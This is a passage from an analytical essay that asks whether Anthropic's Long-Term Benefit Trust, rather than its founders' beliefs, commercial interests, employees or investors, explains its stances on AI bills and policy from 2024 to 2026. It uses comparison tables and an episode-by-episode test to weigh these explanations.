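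xAI, an ordinary company with no mission trust, supported SB 1047 more plainly than Anthropic did. Musk controlled xAI and had called for AI regulation for many years, so his own views are enough to explain the endorsement. He also had a competitive motive, since he was in a legal fight with OpenAI and xAI was a newer company trying to catch up. The bill would have burdened xAI too, but possibly less than the leading companies.

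The case also shows how easily public benefit status can be dropped when one person controls the company. Anthropic's founders could not drop the company's status without the board, and the Trust elects a majority of the board when all seats are filled.

### Why five companies cannot settle the cause

Suppose two of the five companies would have backed SB 1047 for reasons unrelated to governance. There are ten possible pairs, and one of them is Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with mission-bound boards. A perfect match between mission-bound boards and support for the bill would therefore occur by chance one time in ten. The actual result, in which only one of Anthropic and OpenAI backed the bill, would occur by chance six times in ten.

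Comparing more companies would help, but it would not solve the larger problem that founders choose both a company's structure and its stances. Morley and colleagues trace the Trust's origins to "a deep commitment" that came before it. People with that commitment would probably have supported some AI regulation under any corporate form, so Anthropic could have both the Trust and a record of supporting regulation without either causing the other.

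The comparison also lacks the most useful case, a leading AI developer whose investors can vote out its managers. Founders or a nonprofit controlled the other four companies in 2024. The companies also differed in many other ways. For example, Meta gave away the weights of its models and Google rented out computing clusters, so both would have faced parts of SB 1047 that mattered less to a company selling access to a chatbot.

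### Anthropic compared with itself

Following one company over time keeps the founders constant. The next table lists Anthropic's main stances, with the number of sitting directors the Trust had elected and the company's main sources of money at the time. It includes two decisions that were not positions on legislation, because they show what happened to the company's stated principles.

| Date | Stance or decision | Trust-elected directors | Main sources of money |
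|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2024 | Seeks changes to SB 1047, then assesses it favourably | 1 of 4 | Amazon, Google and venture funds |
| April 2025 | Supports chip export caps that cover the Gulf | 1 of 4 | Amazon, Google and venture funds |
| June 2025 | Opposes the ten-year moratorium | 2 of 5 | Amazon, Google and venture funds |
| July 2025 | Decides to seek Gulf money | 2 of 5 | The same, with a new round six weeks away |
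| September 2025 | Endorses SB 53 | 2 of 5 | Series F, $13 billion, including Qatari and Singaporean funds |
| January 2026 | Attacks Nvidia's chip sales to China | 2 of 5 | Series F, with Nvidia and Microsoft due to invest |
| 12 February 2026 | Gives $20 million to a group opposing weak pre-emption | 2 of 5 | Series G, $30 billion, including an Emirati fund |
| 24 to 26 February 2026 | Loosens its pause commitment; refuses the Pentagon's terms | 3 of 6 | Series G |
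| June 2026 | Asks for government power to block dangerous models | 3 of 6 | Series H, $65 billion, and Google's commitment of up to $40 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | Backs the Massachusetts bill; circulates a weaker federal draft | 3 of 6 | The same, with the flotation weeks away |
| November 2026 | Amodei proposes speed limits on AI development | 3 of 6 in October; no later change known | Public shareholders and large technology firms |

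The number of Trust directors in 2025 depends on whether the Trust controlled Daniela Amodei's seat. Fried and Reiter list her as one of the Trust's four directors in April 2026, where loops lists Chris Liddell. If the Trust already controlled her seat in 2025, its directors were a majority when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but only because they included a founder. The lower count, which excludes her, seems more likely. A tribute to the departing trustees in Anthropic's January 2026 announcement named only Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings as examples of directors they had helped appoint, and in April Anthropic said that the Trust's directors "now" made up a majority. From 13 February 2026 the totals are the same under either count.

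Trust-elected directors held a clear majority for 38 days, from 14 April to 22 May 2026, and Anthropic took none of the stances in the table during that period. It published its stricter federal proposals in June, nineteen days after the majority ended, so its staff may have written them while it lasted. This is the best available sign of a link between the Trust's majority and a tougher stance. But the autumn draft was weaker than the June proposals even though the Trust had elected the same share of the board both times, so a change in the number of directors cannot explain the difference.

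The evidence on capital is harder to interpret. Anthropic raised far more money in 2026 than in 2025, and its public demands became stricter as the sums grew. If growing dependence on investors had weakened its stances, those demands should have become less strict.

However, the size of a funding round is a poor measure of how badly a company needs the money. Anthropic spent far more than its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but a year later it no longer did. It was most dependent on investors when it decided to seek Gulf money and was willing to accept a federal transparency standard in place of state laws. Once it had more revenue and cash, it asked for much stronger rules. On this measure, the record fits the view that investors, or fear of losing them, had held the company back.

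The match between Anthropic's finances and its policy stances is far from complete. Anthropic opposed the moratorium while it still depended heavily on outside money, and loosened its pause commitment less than two weeks after raising $30 billion. AI models also became much more capable between 2025 and 2026, and officials took the risks more seriously. Either change would give a company that worried about catastrophe a reason to ask for stricter laws, whatever its finances.

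### Five explanations that do not need the Trust

The founders' beliefs account for more of the record than anything else. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who said the founders left OpenAI primarily because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly, although some also mentioned conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. The founders acted on this concern before Anthropic had investors or a Trust. Their beliefs alone cannot explain the decision on Gulf money, however, because Amodei told staff that he wished Anthropic did not have to make it.

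Regulation could also give Anthropic a commercial advantage. SB 53 mostly required what the company was already doing, so such a law could bind competitors while requiring little change from Anthropic. The investment firm Variant's post *AI Governance* makes a similar point about Anthropic's call for an industry slowdown, which would hold competitors in place while Anthropic was ahead. RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026) asked whether the company's conscience and its interests matched too neatly. Eight days after that article appeared, Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, putting a good deal of business at risk.

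Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is a problem for this explanation. All three could have afforded to comply, so if safety rules generally helped large developers, they should have welcomed the bill. The explanation works better if the rules helped Anthropic in particular because its safety practices were more developed. Even then, it does not explain why Anthropic wanted developers to share liability for catastrophes, which would have exposed it to enormous claims.

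Employees may have mattered most in the Pentagon dispute, when some investors thought Amodei would alienate his staff if he gave in. Many early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and would have been hard to replace. But that same week Anthropic loosened its pause commitment, which safety-minded employees had reason to value. The company has since grown to more than 5,000 people, and former employees said it had at times struggled to preserve its original culture.

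Employees do not always push for safety. At OpenAI in 2023, they helped defeat the board that was supposed to protect the company's mission. Fried and Reiter cite legal scholarship predicting that employees who own stock will care more about profit than about a company's social purpose. Anthropic's employees hold much more valuable stock now than when the company took a position on SB 1047.

Investors may also have chosen Anthropic knowing its views. When 1789 Capital reportedly stayed away for ideological reasons, other funds supplied the money. Investors who chose the company this way have less reason to object to a safety bill. Yet some objected to costly stances. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap openly disagreed with Anthropic's position on military use, and Nvidia invested while Amodei was attacking its chip sales.

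This sorting could itself be an effect of governance if the Trust discouraged investors who wanted more control, but the evidence for that is mixed. TIME reported that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers anxiously asked its general counsel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Some investors may have accepted the Trust because they expected it to cause them little trouble.

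The remaining possibility is that investors never pressed Anthropic on legislation, in which case its stances needed no insulation. No public record shows an investor asking it to change its position on SB 1047, SB 53 or pre-emption. But the reported calls from Lightspeed, Iconiq and Amazon during the Pentagon dispute show that investors were willing to contact managers when enough money was at stake. They may have done the same over a bill without the public learning of it. They may also have stayed silent because they knew they could not change Anthropic's position, in which case governance helped insulate it.

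### What insiders, scholars and critics say about the cause

Anthropic attributes its conduct to its vision rather than to its Trust. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, which helps it recruit staff and win cautious customers.

Former employees and outsiders are less generous to Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Coxon knows the company from inside, but he has publicly staked his reputation on its being reckless. Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for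 AI companies, which has more work to do if people distrust the companies' own promises. Both are mainly judging how Anthropic builds AI, so their criticism is only indirectly relevant to its positions on bills.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School drew on the crisis at OpenAI in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He thought that even creative corporate structures would struggle to tame the profit motive in companies that need large investments. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes his conclusion that good governance can help "in the transitional phase" but that governments must take over.

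Tallarita has no known stake in any of these companies, though he has defended this view in public for three years. He would have predicted that Anthropic would loosen its pause commitment, but not that it would refuse the Pentagon's terms. He wrote before Anthropic took any of the stances in the table, so his argument is a forecast rather than an explanation of them. Anthropic's requests for regulation rest on a similar belief that companies cannot manage catastrophic risk without government.

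Fried and Reiter worried that mission guardians would do too much as well as too little. They argued that guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had hurt or endangered investors and also set back their own mission. Anthropic had avoided anything similar, but Fried and Reiter wrote, "We don't know why." They listed several possible reasons, including the company's youth, the particular people in charge and shareholders' power to override the trustees, but were confident only that the override made such a crisis less likely.

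That admission is useful because it comes from two scholars who studied the structure closely. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He does not name the dispute, so readers cannot tell whether the work might have influenced his view of Anthropic. The paper also describes an override that belonged to investors in general. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that founders and employees hold this power together, which would make the override a weaker tool for outside investors.

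Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also said he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. If managers can make that decision without the board, they can presumably also write to a legislator without it.

An abstract on LexBlog identifies the same gap in legal terms, arguing that PBC law does not reach "sustained commercial pressure that never triggers a formal checkpoint". A series of small concessions in negotiations over a bill would fit that description. The abstract also cites the Pentagon dispute to argue that a government can act against a company in ways the company's governance cannot resist.

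Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with "bold stands", some of them at substantial cost, and calls other decisions deeply disappointing. He mentions its unusual governance alongside those stands but does not say that the governance produced them. He wants stronger safety rules and so has reason to judge compromises harshly, which makes his praise for the costly stands stronger evidence than praise from a supporter of the company would be.

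### The four-part test, episode by episode

On public evidence, only Anthropic's limits on military use meet the first three parts of the test, and the investors in that case are known to have asked for a settlement, not for Anthropic to drop the limits. In each of the other episodes, evidence of pressure is missing, the stance cost investors little, or the stance changed.

| Episode | Was it costly to investors? | Did investors press against it? | Did it hold? | Was governance the reason? |
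|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Probably | Some opposed the bill publicly; no known request to Anthropic | Yes, but it was conditional from the start | No sign of it |
| Limits on chips for the Gulf, from April 2025 | Probably, for Gulf funds | No known request, but Amodei expected "soft power" | Unclear after the Gulf funds invested | No sign of it |
| Opposition to the moratorium, June 2025 | Probably, for Amazon and Google | No known request | Yes | No sign of it |
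| Reluctance to seek Gulf money, until July 2025 | It limited the company's access to capital | No known request; Amodei cited the need for capital | No | No known resistance from the board or Trust |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Barely | No known request | Yes, for the three weeks until it became law | No sign of it |
| Chip sales to China, January 2026 | Yes, for Nvidia | Unknown | Yes | Unlikely; Amodei had long held this view |
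| Political donation, February 2026 | The sum was small, but it risked angering the White House | No known request | Yes | No sign of it |
| Pause commitment, February 2026 | Potentially very costly | No known request | No | The board had to approve the change; the trustees could only advise |
| Limits on military use, February 2026 | Yes | Yes, some reportedly asked for a settlement | Yes | Unknown; beliefs, staff and customers also explain it |
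| Stricter federal rules, June 2026 | Yes, if Congress adopted them | No known request | Partly; the autumn draft was weaker, and Anthropic promised to revise it | No sign that the Trust reviewed the draft |
| Massachusetts evaluations, autumn 2026 | Yes, and Google disagreed | No known request | Publicly yes, but the federal draft would probably have overridden the bill | No sign of it |
| Speed limits on development, November 2026 | Yes, if they became law | No known request | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
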